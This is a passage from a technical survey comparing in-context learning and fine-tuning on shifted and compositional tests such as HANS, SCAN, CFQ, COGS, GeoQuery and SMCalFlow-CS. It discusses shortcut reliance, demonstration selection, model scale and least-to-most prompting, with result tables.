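Mueller and colleagues' results give less support to the code hypothesis, because models with more code in their pretraining have no clear advantage on HANS. The results also distinguish between types of overlap, which Mosbach and colleagues could not do because they tested only one. The figures below are accuracies on non-entailed pairs, where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The number before each arrow is for plain demonstrations, and the number after it is for chain-of-thought prompting, in which each demonstration includes a few sentences of reasoning before the answer and the model writes its own reasoning for the test item.

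| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | 99 → 94 | 70 → 48 | 74 → 35 |
| GPT-4 | 94 → 92 | 48 → 46 | 49 → 35 |
| PaLM | 97 → 94 | 57 → 57 | 27 → 13 |
| Llama 2 | 99 → 91 | 78 → 51 | 27 → 11 |
| CodeLlama | 96 → 100 | 56 → 89 | 55 → 47 |

With plain demonstrations, these models make almost no errors on lexical overlap, but PaLM and Llama 2 get nearly three quarters of the constituent items wrong. Mosbach and colleagues compared the methods on lexical overlap, the part of HANS that is easiest for strong prompted models. They chose it because preliminary runs showed similar trends on the other parts, but those runs used OPT.

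The wording of the prompt also makes a large difference. Si and colleagues measured 42% for code-davinci-002 on non-entailed constituent pairs, compared with 74% here. Both prompts used random MNLI examples but differed in the number of demonstrations and the phrasing of the question.

As with Si and colleagues' prompts, so few random MNLI pairs are unlikely to have taught the models this shortcut, but chain-of-thought demonstrations could have. They name the agent, object and verb in the two sentences, then give the answer without explaining how it follows. In one case, the model swapped the verbs of the two sentences and then concluded that "The lawyer was advised by the actor" entails "The lawyer advised the actor".

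The effect was largest for text-davinci-001. Its accuracy fell from 82% to 2% on non-entailed pairs and rose from 56% to 99% on entailed pairs, so it was answering "yes" almost every time. CodeLlama is the exception in the table, but while its accuracy rose on non-entailed subsequence items, it fell from 95% to 50% on entailed items of the same type. It had become more likely to answer "no" without getting better at distinguishing entailed from non-entailed items.

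In question formation, chain-of-thought prompting tended to raise ID accuracy without changing OOD accuracy. An experimenter who tuned the prompt on ID items would have kept chain-of-thought prompting without noticing that it didn't help on OOD items. Choosing fine-tuning checkpoints by ID accuracy has the same problem.

Mueller and colleagues also wrote demonstrations that assigned the parts of each sentence to Python variables with names such as "main_subject". Code-davinci-002 and GPT-4 reached 97% with these. When nonsense words such as "wug" and "dax" replaced the names, code-davinci-002 fell to 76% and GPT-4 only to 96%. Code-davinci-002 had evidently relied on prior knowledge about subjects and verbs, whereas GPT-4 could follow the procedure without meaningful names.

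### Correct demonstrations that lower accuracy

A more direct test is to put a misleading pattern into the prompt and see whether the model applies it elsewhere. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, did this with SST-2, a dataset of sentences labelled positive or negative. They changed demonstrations such as "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" (positive) to "I can't say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" (negative). Every label was still correct, and the test sentences did not change.

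Llama-2-7B scored 96.4% with 32 unedited demonstrations but 56.9% with 32 edited ones, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 98.2% to 66.0%. Some models did worse with edited demonstrations than with none.

Every demonstration and test item came with an instruction to classify sentiment, so the models had not just lost track of the task. Replacing demonstrations with neutral facts, such as "The sun rises in the east", also did little harm. Qiu and colleagues think that a prompt full of negations leads the model to treat reversal as part of the rule, so it reverses the sentiment of ordinary sentences too. If they are right, the model learns a shortcut from the prompt even though the examples contain no errors.

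A few unedited demonstrations can help, depending on their position in the prompt. When 28 of the 32 demonstrations were edited, Llama-2-7B averaged 72.9% with the four unedited ones in random positions, but scored only 58.1% with all four at the start, farthest from the test sentence.

Newer and larger models are much less susceptible to these shortcuts. The largest Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models that Qiu and colleagues tested lost almost nothing on SST-2. On hard logic problems, where they added distracting facts to all eight demonstrations and shuffled the premises, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 57.8% to 51.9%, slightly below its 53.0% without demonstrations, while Qwen3.5-27B fell only from 87.1% to 86.6%. This fits poorly with the idea that stronger in-context learners should be better at learning shortcuts from a prompt. Perhaps they learn the shortcuts but are also better at recognising when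 a pattern doesn't apply.

Shifts not designed to mislead can have a similar effect. In *On Distributional Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Classification*, Hatanpää, Smith and Kumar (2025) tested six families of open models on several classification tasks. They took demonstrations from one domain or dialect and test items from another, and also used adversarial test items. Accuracy was significantly lower than with matching demonstrations, and it fell further as they added more demonstrations. Smith and colleagues saw the same tendency in Megatron-Turing NLG on HANS. Min and colleagues found that GPT-J did worse on multiple-choice questions when given demonstrations with inputs from an unrelated corpus than when given no demonstrations.

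Hatanpää and colleagues then replaced the demonstrations in the prompt with a description of the target distribution, which closed the gap to a model with matching demonstrations. The description gave the model information about the test items that the demonstrations lacked, so the result does not show that demonstrations are useless under a shift. As with using 50 HANS items to choose a checkpoint, a little information about the shift recovered most of the lost performance.

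Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024) found in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations* that even transformers trained specifically to learn classification tasks from context lost accuracy when a spurious feature stopped predicting the label.

### Arguing for every possible label

Honda and Oka propose a remedy, X²-ICL, that requires no knowledge of the shift. It builds on an earlier method, X-ICL, which adds an explanation of the correct label to each demonstration. A language model writes these explanations, using one human-checked example per label as a guide. X²-ICL adds an explanation for every label, including the wrong ones. For an inference item, the demonstration contains arguments for entailment, neutral and contradiction, followed by the correct answer. The model then writes an argument for each label of the test item and picks the label with the most valid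 reasoning.

Honda and Oka used eight demonstrations and tested five models on eight shifted datasets. The demonstrations came from SNLI for HANS, from QQP for PAWS, and from round 1 of ANLI for ANLI itself. Honda and Oka count all three ANLI rounds as OOD, including round 1, because the annotators differed between rounds. Each cell below gives accuracy with plain ICL, then with X²-ICL.

| Model | HANS | ANLI round 3 | PAWS | SNLI (ID) | QQP (ID) |
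|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.1 → 88.9 | 61.6 → 67.7 | 65.2 → 70.9 | 91.0 → 90.3 | 83.7 → 78.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86.9 → 88.4 | 64.1 → 67.1 | 65.2 → 69.8 | 89.8 → 82.7 | 83.0 → 80.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.1 → 85.4 | 59.5 → 67.4 | 58.1 → 66.4 | 87.2 → 84.0 | 81.1 → 81.6 |
| Phi-4 14B | 81.0 → 84.5 | 61.3 → 63.4 | 69.5 → 75.9 | 85.5 → 80.5 | 81.1 → 70.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 74.7 → 81.7 | 49.9 → 49.7 | 48.6 → 42.0 | 59.6 → 66.1 | 74.3 → 74.2 |

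For each model, X²-ICL beat both plain ICL and X-ICL on at least six of the eight shifted datasets. Its gains on HANS range from 0.8 points for GPT-4o, well within the variation between sets of demonstrations, to 12.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The method usually lowers in-distribution accuracy, so the narrower gap between in-distribution and shifted accuracy overstates the improvement. GPT-4o's gap between QQP and PAWS shrinks from 18.5 points to 8.0, but 4.8 of those 10.5 points come from lower accuracy on QQP.

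Much of the benefit of X²-ICL comes from reasoning of any kind. On ANLI, GPT-4o averages 64.4% over the three rounds with plain ICL and 70.9% with X²-ICL. Adding only an instruction to think step by step, without explanations in the demonstrations, gives 68.8%, about two thirds of the gain. An instruction to consider each label, also without examples of how to do it, gave no further improvement because GPT-4o often did not follow it and reasoned in its usual way.

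These results seem to contradict Mueller and colleagues, who found that written reasoning often increased reliance on shortcuts, but the two studies used different models and different kinds of reasoning. Honda and Oka's explanations argue for a label, whereas Mueller and colleagues' list parts of speech and then give an answer. Even so, the X-ICL explanations, which argue only for the correct label, lowered GPT-4o's HANS score from 88.1% to 86.4%.

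Choosing better demonstrations is an alternative when labelled data is plentiful. Honda and Oka tried a method that searches up to 44,000 labelled examples for a varied set similar to each test item. With GPT-4o, it did slightly better than X²-ICL on PAWS (72.3% against 70.9%) but much worse on round 2 of ANLI (58.7% against 67.6%). X²-ICL needs only eight labelled demonstrations and three annotated explanations for an inference task. However, it takes more computation, because the model writes an argument for every label, and it can't handle open-ended tasks, which have no fixed list of labels.

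## Semantic parsing: how each method changes with model size

In semantic parsing, a model must produce a whole formal expression rather than choose from a short list of labels. On most compositional tests, fine-tuned models beat prompted models thousands of times their size, the reverse of GPT-3's results on PAWS and the contrast sets. But prompted models improve steadily as they grow, while fine-tuned models often don't. Their errors suggest that larger fine-tuned models rely more on the outputs they were trained on.

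### Five datasets

SCAN pairs simple commands with sequences of actions. The input "look opposite left twice" has this output:

> `TURN_LEFT TURN_LEFT LOOK TURN_LEFT TURN_LEFT LOOK`

GeoQuery has 880 questions about US geography, written by people. In one of them, "how high is the highest point in m0", m0 stands for the name of a place. The output is a nested query:

> `answer ( elevation_1 ( highest ( intersection ( place , loc_2 ( m0 ) ) ) ) )`

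Read from the inside out, the query finds things located in m0, keeps those that are places, picks the highest and returns its elevation.

| Dataset | Task | What is new in the compositional tests |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN | Commands to actions | Longer sequences, or "jump" in a long command after appearing only alone |
| COGS | English sentences to logical formulas | Known words and phrases in new grammatical roles, and deeper nesting |
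| CFQ | Questions to queries for the Freebase database | New combinations of known elements |
| GeoQuery | Geography questions to queries | New query templates, new combinations or longer queries |
| SMCalFlow-CS | Requests to an assistant, turned into programs | Requests that involve both a calendar and an organisation chart |

COGS tests lexical and structural generalisation. In one lexical case, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject in training but as an object in the test. In one structural case, phrases like "the cake on the plate" appear only as objects in training, but the test uses similar phrases, such as "the pizza in the oven", as subjects.

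CFQ's main tests are maximum compound divergence (MCD) splits. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) describes the two quantities used to define them. Atom divergence measures how much the frequencies of basic elements differ between training and test data, and compound divergence measures the same for combinations of elements. Both range from 0 to 1. An MCD split keeps atom divergence low while making compound divergence as high as possible.

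Suppose the training set is "walk twice" and "run thrice", and the test set is "walk thrice" and "run twice". Each of the four words makes up a quarter of each set, so atom divergence is 0. The sets have no combination in common, so compound divergence is 1. Real questions contain many overlapping combinations, so they can't be split this cleanly. GeoQuery's "TMCD" splits apply the same idea to its queries. In all of these splits, the reference set is the adaptation data.

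### From 60 million to 540 billion weights

In *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (2022), Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (a different team from Qiu, Peng and colleagues) tested two of Google's model families, T5 and PaLM, on four of these datasets. They fine-tuned T5 at five sizes, from 60 million to 11 billion weights, and PaLM at 8 and 62 billion. They prompted PaLM at 8, 62 and 540 billion. They also used prompt tuning on T5, freezing the model and training only 100 extra vectors placed before each input.

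Each ICL prompt contained the training examples most similar to the test item, up to 1,920 tokens. An answer counted as correct only if the whole expression matched. The table gives accuracy on the compositional tests, averaged over three splits for CFQ and for GeoQuery TMCD. The SMCalFlow-CS training set has 20,957 single-domain requests and, in the version shown, 32 that involve both domains.

| Method | Model | COGS | CFQ MCD | GeoQuery TMCD | GeoQuery length | SMCalFlow-CS |
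|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | T5 60M | 88.7 | 27.8 | 68.3 | 40.3 | 58.6 |
| Fine-tuning | T5 11B | 89.8 | 36.7 | 67.6 | 38.5 | 59.2 |
| Fine-tuning | PaLM 8B | 90.6 | 34.0 | 69.6 | 43.6 | 46.4 |
| Fine-tuning | PaLM 62B | 93.6 | 53.4 | 72.7 | 44.2 | 51.1 |
| Prompt tuning | T5 60M | 66.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 | 32.1 | 0.0 |
| Prompt tuning | T5 11B | 89.5 | 38.1 | 81.2 | 41.5 | 23.6 |
| ICL | PaLM 8B | 32.1 | 1.0 | 42.5 | 28.8 | 2.5 |
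| ICL | PaLM 62B | 44.8 | 4.3 | 52.6 | 40.6 | 6.4 |
| ICL | PaLM 540B | 58.8 | 8.4 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 11.7 |

The largest T5 has about 180 times as many weights as the smallest, yet after fine-tuning their scores differ by less than two points everywhere except on CFQ. Qiu and colleagues describe fine-tuning curves as generally flat or negative, except on CFQ. That description fits T5 better than PaLM, whose fine-tuned scores rise from 8B to 62B in all five columns, although two model sizes give only weak evidence of a trend.

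In-context learning improves with model size in every column, but the 540B model still scores lower than the fine-tuned 60M T5 on everything except GeoQuery's length split, where it beats every fine-tuned model by at least 13 points.

Small differences in the table mean little because Qiu and colleagues ran each experiment once, and with 360 test items an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 2.6 points. They also chose training settings on smaller models, which may have held back the larger ones. The models still had room to improve where the curves are flat, since faulty annotations and similar problems explained only about 15% of errors on GeoQuery's compositional splits and 10% on SMCalFlow-CS's cross-domain ones.

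In *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, Orhan (2021) fine-tuned two sizes of T5 on seven SCAN splits. Average accuracy rose from 65.2% with 220 million parameters to 76.3% with 3 billion, but on the split with longer outputs, accuracy fell from 13.5% to 8.3%. Without pretraining, the larger model averaged only 3.3%, so the benefit of size depended on pretraining.

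### The same PaLM, prompted and fine-tuned

Qiu and colleagues both fine-tuned and prompted PaLM 62B, so the two methods can be compared on the same model. Each cell gives in-distribution accuracy, then accuracy on the compositional test.

| Dataset | Fine-tuned | Prompted | Relative gap, fine-tuned | Relative gap, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COGS | 100.0 → 93.6 | 63.2 → 44.8 | 6% | 29% |
| CFQ MCD | 99.2 → 53.4 | 33.2 → 4.3 | 46% | 87% |
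| GeoQuery TMCD | 92.5 → 72.7 | 81.4 → 52.6 | 21% | 35% |
| GeoQuery length | 92.5 → 44.2 | 81.4 → 40.6 | 52% | 50% |
| SMCalFlow-CS | 81.7 → 51.1 | 48.3 → 6.4 | 37% | 87% |

Prompting is less accurate than fine-tuning on both kinds of test, and its accuracy usually falls by a larger proportion on the compositional one. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that leaving the weights unchanged makes a model more robust in general.

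However, fine-tuning used every training example, while a prompt held only a fraction of them. On CFQ, fine-tuning used up to 95,743 examples and a prompt held about 13. ICL comes closest to fine-tuning in performance on GeoQuery, where the training sets for the compositional splits have about 440 examples and a prompt held 43 to 59.

ICL is also at a disadvantage because the output languages probably appear rarely or never in pretraining data. COGS, for instance, represents "a boy", "the boy" and "James" in three different ways. Fine-tuned models learned the distinction, but prompted models often got it wrong even with many examples of each form in the prompt, which lowered their score by 29 points. So some of ICL's errors come from not knowing the notation rather than from failing to combine known parts.

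### Why a larger fine-tuned model can do worse

Larger models make fewer syntax errors. Given "make an event with my manager", the fine-tuned 60M T5 produces the right functions but leaves out closing brackets, while the 11B model gets the whole parse right. If nothing else changed, accuracy should rise with size.

Other errors become more common. Take the request "Please schedule Tuesday morning meeting with my team". A correct program has to look up the team in the organisation chart and add its members to the event. The 60M T5 writes this part correctly:

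> `(Event.attendees_? (AttendeeListHasPeople (FindTeamOf (toRecipient (CurrentUser)))))`

The 11B T5 writes this instead:

> `(Event.subject_? (?= "Team Meeting"))`

The second program creates an event called "Team Meeting" with no invitees. It is a valid calendar command that uses only calendar functions, as do thousands of training examples. Nearly all the fine-tuning data stays within one domain, and the larger model follows that pattern by turning the words about the team into a title.

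Qiu and colleagues found that on SMCalFlow-CS, larger fine-tuned models more often produced programs that used only one domain. On GeoQuery, larger fine-tuned models more often copied a training output exactly, which is always wrong when the test requires a new combination. Neither error became more common with size under prompt tuning or ICL.

In a third pattern, the model replaces a shorter piece of the output with one that was more common in training. For "what river flows through m0", the 11B T5 used `loc_2` (located in) after `river` instead of `traverse_2` (flows through). In the training data, `loc_2` follows `river` 51 times and `traverse_2` follows it only 4 times. In 72% of this model's errors on that split, the wrong three-token sequence was more common in training than the right one.

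That figure is weaker evidence of a bias towards common sequences than it seems. The split deliberately tests combinations that are rare in training, so even a model that makes mistakes at random will often give a wrong answer that is more common in training than the right one. The comparison between methods is better evidence. The bias shrank with size in prompted models, but larger fine-tuned models didn't reliably show less of it.

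On GeoQuery's length split, fine-tuned T5 models produce shorter outputs as they grow, while prompted PaLM models produce longer outputs, closer to the correct length. This helps explain why the 540B PaLM model does best on this split.

Freezing the weights is not enough to produce good generalisation. Prompt-tuned T5 11B beats the fine-tuned version by almost 14 points on GeoQuery TMCD, but it trails by 36 points on SMCalFlow-CS, and with 8 cross-domain examples it scores zero. Perhaps training 100 vectors is not enough to capture a pattern from so few examples.

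The training data also affects how much a model can generalise. Moisio and colleagues argue that COGS's structural tests are harder for transformers than its lexical ones because the training set has many words but few rules for building phrases. For example, "a cat" and "a cat on a mat" are noun phrases built by different rules. The paper calls the number of such rules "type diversity". When Moisio and colleagues varied this diversity in SCAN and COGS, it correlated equally with generalisation to new words and to new structures. They note that this contradicts the earlier view that compound divergence explains the difficulty. A fine-tuned model may therefore fail on a new structure because its training set contained little evidence that the structure was reusable.

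### Choosing the demonstrations

A prompt has room for a few dozen demonstrations at most, so the choice of demonstrations matters far more than for NLI. Suppose the request is "Schedule a meeting with my manager". The training example with the most similar wording is "Schedule a meeting with Alex", but "Who is my manager" is more useful because it shows how to query the organisation chart. Qiu and colleagues found that the examples retrieved by BM25, a standard word-matching retriever, contained all the symbols needed for the output in only 58% of cross-domain development items. A fine-tuned model avoids this problem because it trains on the whole dataset.

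An oracle retriever, which picks demonstrations that share as many pieces as possible with the correct output, raised accuracy on the cross-domain development items from 9.5% to 43.5%. It isn't a fair competitor to fine-tuning, because it needs the correct output to choose the prompt, and the demonstrations then reveal which functions that output contains. The result is useful as a rough guide to how much a better retriever could help.

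Even with the oracle, PaLM 540B scored 69.0% on COGS and 22.4% on CFQ, below the smallest fine-tuned T5. Having the right symbols in the prompt is also not enough for accurate parsing, since PaLM got only 30% of cross-domain development items right when a weaker oracle supplied every symbol needed.

*Diverse Demonstrations Improve In-context Compositional Generalization* (Levy, Bogin and Berant, 2022) introduced a way to choose better demonstrations without access to the answer. A fine-tuned T5 first drafts a program for the test item. The method then breaks the draft into sub-expressions and, for each one, starting with the largest, retrieves a similar training example that contains it. As a result, the 24 demonstrations in the prompt cover different parts of the answer instead of all repeating the same part. The prompted model was OpenAI's code-davinci-002.

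| Model and demonstrations | GeoQuery TMCD | GeoQuery length | SMCalFlow-CS, 8 cross-domain examples | SMCalFlow-CS, 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large, fine-tuned | 73.5 | 37.2 | 6.9 | 53.6 |
| PaLM 540B, most similar | 63.6 | 57.9 | 4.7 | 11.7 |
| code-davinci-002, most similar | 69.4 | 65.8 | 25.8 | 43.9 |
| code-davinci-002, covering the parts | 76.3 | 70.0 | 36.7 | 64.7 |

With good demonstrations, the prompted model outperforms the fine-tuned T5 on all four tests, though not on GeoQuery's template split (81.6% against 83.8%). Better retrieval is only part of the reason. With 32 cross-domain examples, switching from PaLM to code-davinci-002 adds 32 points, and changing the demonstrations adds another 21. So the finding that prompted models do worse than much smaller fine-tuned ones does not hold for every prompted model.

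The winning method needs a fine-tuned model to write the drafts, so it isn't pure ICL. Without cross-domain training examples, the fine-tuned T5 scored 0%, and so did code-davinci-002 when it relied on T5's drafts. Levy and colleagues therefore also tried choosing prompt examples that cover the words of the request, which needs no draft. In a smaller test, this scored 35% without cross-domain examples and 70% with 32 of them, compared with 0% and 50% for the fine-tuned T5.

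### Four model families with demonstrations from either half

Hosseini and colleagues measured how ICL's generalisation gap changes with model size in OPT, BLOOM, CodeGen and Codex, using the two-way design in which each half of a dataset supplies both demonstrations and test items. On GeoQuery, larger models had smaller relative gaps in all four families. CodeGen and Codex generally had higher OOD accuracy and smaller gaps than OPT and BLOOM. GeoQuery's nested expressions look like program code, so pretraining on code may have helped, but it can't be the whole explanation because BLOOM's pretraining data also included code.

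On SCAN and CFQ, every model outside the Codex family scored close to zero, so the gaps for those models were not meaningful. With demonstrations from the other half of SCAN, even the larger Codex model, DaVinci, got only 16% of outputs correct, and the smaller one, Cushman, got 2%. Their relative gaps were similar despite this eightfold difference in OOD accuracy.

Adding demonstrations didn't have a consistent effect either. Increasing the number from 1 to 10 narrowed Codex's relative gap on CFQ and GeoQuery but widened it on SCAN.

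These scores also benefit from an oracle, because Hosseini and colleagues chose demonstrations to cover the rarest elements of both the test input and its correct output. With five demonstrations, coverage was almost complete, so missing vocabulary can't explain the 16% on SCAN. Prompts that break the command into steps score far higher.

### Newer models

Fine-tuned models of modest size have improved a lot on CFQ. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026), fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B averaged 81.1% and 78.7% on the three MCD splits. PaLM 62B averaged 53.4%, but the comparison is rough because the test samples and output formats differ. Progress on length generalisation has been much slower. The two fine-tuned models scored 11.9% and 18.4% on SCAN's length split, not far from the 13.5% that Orhan got from a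 small T5 in 2021.

Fu and Liu also found the type of overfitting that appeared in T5. When fine-tuned models got a new combination wrong, they often reproduced a familiar one. Reinforcement learning reduced this tendency. In their method, the model generates eight answers to each training input, and training makes the better ones more likely. Llama's average on CFQ rose to 83.1–83.9%, depending on the reward, and its score on SCAN's length split rose to 18.5–23.4%.

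Most of the gain was in the model's top answer. When the models could make several attempts, the two training methods did about equally well. So models trained with ordinary fine-tuning could often produce the right combination but ranked a common training pattern above it.

*CompoST* (Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano, 2025) shows how quickly the benefit of fine-tuning can disappear as test questions get further from the training data. The benchmark's questions were generated by linking facts from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. For example, a model might train on questions about "the spouse of Michelle Obama and parent of Malia Obama" and "the spouse of the child of Marian Shields Robinson", then be tested on one that combines the two descriptions. The training questions contained up to 75%, 50% or 25% of the links in the largest questions.

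In the last two columns below, the prompt also contains up to ten solved questions that together cover every part of the test question. The scores are F1, where 1 is perfect, for the best model of each type on the largest questions.

| Links in the training questions | Fine-tuned | Prompted | Fine-tuned, parts in prompt | Prompted, parts in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 75% | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
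| Up to 50% | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Up to 25% | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.51 |

The first two scores in the bottom row come from the same model, GPT-4o-mini. It scored 0.95 on the training questions with fine-tuning and 0.36 with prompting, but fine-tuning gave it almost no advantage on the largest test questions.

The low scores for ordinary prompting are weak evidence about composition, because the prompted models often couldn't supply DBpedia's names for things. On the hardest set, they scored only 0.51 even on questions about a single fact. When the prompt includes all the parts, prompting beats fine-tuning on two of the three sets. However, those two columns compare a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini with a prompted Llama 3.3, and the middle row shows the opposite result. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may overfit more, but say the cause of the reversal is unclear.

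### Fine-tuning with demonstrations in the prompt

The fine-tuned model in the fourth column was trained on prompts that already contained solved examples, which is called in-context fine-tuning. Combining fine-tuning with ICL in this way works very well when test items resemble the training data. Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, compared fine-tuning, ICL and the combination on the same Gemma 2 models and 23 reasoning tasks. With 30 examples per task, the 27B model averaged 62.6% with fine-tuning, 64.6% with ICL and 72.3% with both. With about 150 examples, fine-tuning and the combination each gained about ten points, reaching 72.6% and 81.8%, while ICL did not improve (64.2%).

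On compositional tests, the choice of training demonstrations can make the combination much better or much worse than ordinary fine-tuning. Levy and colleagues trained T5-large with three demonstrations per item:

| Demonstrations in training → at test time | GeoQuery, in distribution | GeoQuery template | GeoQuery TMCD | SMCalFlow-CS, 8 cross-domain examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None → none | 92.5 | 83.8 | 73.5 | 9.7 |
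| Most similar → most similar | 90.7 | 54.7 | 57.4 | 8.8 |
| Random → random | 93.2 | 85.0 | 76.8 | 28.3 |
| Loosely related → covering the parts | 93.1 | 85.9 | 77.6 | 30.5 |

(The SMCalFlow-CS scores use a simplified program format, so they are not comparable with the earlier ones.)

Training with the most similar demonstrations lowers the score by 29 points on the template split but by less than 2 in distribution. Levy and colleagues call the problem over-copying. During training, one of the demonstrations usually contains most of the answer, so the model learns to copy large pieces from that demonstration. On a compositional test, no single demonstration contains the whole structure, and the model has had little practice combining parts of several.

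Their remedy is to train with less helpful demonstrations. For each symbol in a predicted answer, the method picks a random training example that contains that symbol. The model then has to assemble the answer itself, and it benefits from better demonstrations at test time.

*Contrast Matters* tests a training mixture meant to keep the benefits of both random and closely matched demonstrations. Some training prompts contain only random examples, some only close matches, and others combine random examples with one chosen for its similarity to the input. Some also include a paraphrase of the input with its correct answer. On semantic parsing in Spanish, German and French, models trained on this mixture matched or beat the alternatives whether or not the test prompt contained a close match. None of these tests used a compositional split.

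## SCAN and CFQ with prompts that spell out the decomposition

In SCAN's length split, the test commands require longer action sequences than the training commands. With ordinary demonstrations, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 gets about one test command in six right. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, raised this to 99.7% by also showing the model how to break a long command into shorter ones. Part of the generalisation therefore comes from the people who wrote those breakdowns. The model still contributes a lot, since weaker models do much worse with the same prompts. Fine-tuning on written-out steps hasn't produced the same result, at least on the two simpler tasks where researchers compared the methods.

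### One long command, step by step

Least-to-most prompting uses two prompts. The first has eight demonstrations of breaking a command into parts. The second has 14 demonstrations of translating short commands into actions, most with an explanation.

The command "look around right thrice and walk twice", for example, requires 26 actions. With the first prompt, the model breaks it into "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". A program then gives the model these commands one at a time, followed by the whole command. Each time, the prompt contains the 14 translation demonstrations and all the answers so far.

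| Command | Answer |
|---|---|
| look right | `"TURN_RIGHT" + "LOOK"` |
| look around right | `("TURN_RIGHT" + "LOOK") * 4` |
| look around right thrice | `("TURN_RIGHT" + "LOOK") * 4 * 3` |
| walk twice | `"WALK" * 2` |
| look around right thrice and walk twice | `("TURN_RIGHT" + "LOOK") * 4 * 3 + "WALK" * 2` |

By the third row, the prompt already contains the answer for "look around right", and the model only has to repeat it three times. The Python notation keeps the prompts short, and a script expands it into actions afterwards.

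Zhou and colleagues compared this method with two others that use the same 14 commands. The ordinary prompt gives only their actions, while the chain-of-thought prompt adds the explanations but no breakdowns. These are the accuracies on the length split:

| Prompt | code-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 (100 commands) | code-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.4 | 6.0 | 16.7 |
| Chain-of-thought | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.2 |
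| Least-to-most | 60.7 | 76.0 | 99.7 |

The explanations alone didn't help, so the gain comes from breaking up the command and solving it piece by piece. Code-davinci-002 did equally well on SCAN's other splits.

### A pattern missing from the training set

Fine-tuned models do badly on this split even with about 17,000 training commands, but their results aren't directly comparable with those from least-to-most prompting. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) explains why the split is hard. Training outputs stop at 22 actions, and a command like "walk around left thrice" needs 24, so the training set has no examples of this pattern, which appears in about 80% of the test commands.

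A model that failed on all of those and got the rest right would score about 20%. Several very different systems come close. The best neural network in the original 2018 experiments scored 20.8%, code-davinci-002 scored 16.7% with an ordinary prompt, and Qwen-2.5-7B scored 18.4% when Fu and Liu fine-tuned it. Even with ten attempts at each command, the models in their experiments solved at most 24.4%. The match is only suggestive, because a model could also score 20% by getting a different set of commands right.

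One of Zhou and colleagues' eight breakdown demonstrations is "look around right thrice and walk". This command belongs to the test set because it requires 25 actions and contains the pattern missing from the fine-tuning data. The prompt doesn't give the command's actions, but it does show how to break that pattern down. A cleaner test would replace the command with "look around right twice and walk", which needs only 17 actions, and check whether the model still handles "thrice".

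The 14 translation demonstrations are short, with at most eight actions each. But Zhou and colleagues chose them to cover the meaning of every SCAN command, and choosing them this way takes knowledge of the whole language. Fourteen commands drawn at random would probably leave some of those meanings out.

### The dynamic version for CFQ and COGS

SCAN has a vocabulary of about 20 words, and its commands can be split into parts much like arithmetic expressions. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) adapted the method to CFQ and COGS, whose sentences are closer to ordinary English. These sentences are harder to split, and one prompt can't hold all the vocabulary. The translation of a phrase can also depend on the rest of the sentence. In one CFQ question, "a art director" (the dataset's own grammar) becomes a condition that someone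 is an art director, while in another it becomes a statement that someone art-directed a particular film.

Dynamic least-to-most prompting has three stages. An example question is "What was produced by a art director that M1 and M2 employed", where M1 and M2 stand for names.

1. A series of prompts has the model parse the question, identifying its clauses, noun phrases and verb phrases. This produces a tree.
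2. A program searches a pool of 1,000 training questions for demonstrations whose trees match parts of this one. It looks for large matching pieces first, then for examples of each phrase. For "M1 and M2 employed", it prefers a demonstration with "M1 and M2 produced" to one with "art director employed", because the structure is closer. Each question gets between 4 and 35 demonstrations.
3. The model translates a series of increasingly complex questions, such as "What was produced by a art director", and then the full question. Each is a complete sentence, so its phrases have enough context, and the earlier answers stay in the prompt.

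With code-davinci-002, this method scored 94.3%, 95.3% and 95.5% on CFQ's three MCD splits. The table compares its average with the results of earlier systems, all of which were trained on the full training set.

| System | CFQ average | COGS |
|---|---|---|
| T5-base, fine-tuned | 34.6 | 89.8 |
| T5-3B, fine-tuned | 49.5 | – |
| HPD, a specialised decoder | 69.0 | – |
| T5-3B, fine-tuned with a reformulated output language | 83.9 | – |
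| LeAR, which learns rules for combining phrases | 90.9 | 97.7 |
| T5-base, fine-tuned with extra examples from a learned grammar | – | 99.5 |
| code-davinci-002, dynamic least-to-most | 95.0 | 99.2 |

The CFQ pool is about 1% of the training data. For COGS, Drozdov and colleagues hand-picked 89 examples, about 0.4% of its training data, and added 28 fixed demonstrations to the prompt. Neither percentage includes the demonstrations that teach parsing.

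Decomposition accounts for only part of the CFQ result. On 500 questions from the first split, ordinary prompts scored 80.8%, chain-of-thought prompts 87.2% and the dynamic method 94.4%. PaLM 540B averaged 8.4% on CFQ with ordinary prompts, so most of the improvement over PaLM was present without decomposition. Drozdov and colleagues used a different model, and for the two simpler methods they took a vote among 16 outputs.

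They also spent about an hour replacing 52 of the database's property names with readable ones, such as "art_directed". This probably matters much more for prompting than for fine-tuning, because a prompt has few examples to learn an obscure name from. When they fine-tuned T5-base with the same changes, its scores stayed within one or two points of the published ones. PaLM's low score on CFQ may therefore be due in large part to unfamiliar notation.

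### Who supplies the compositional rule?

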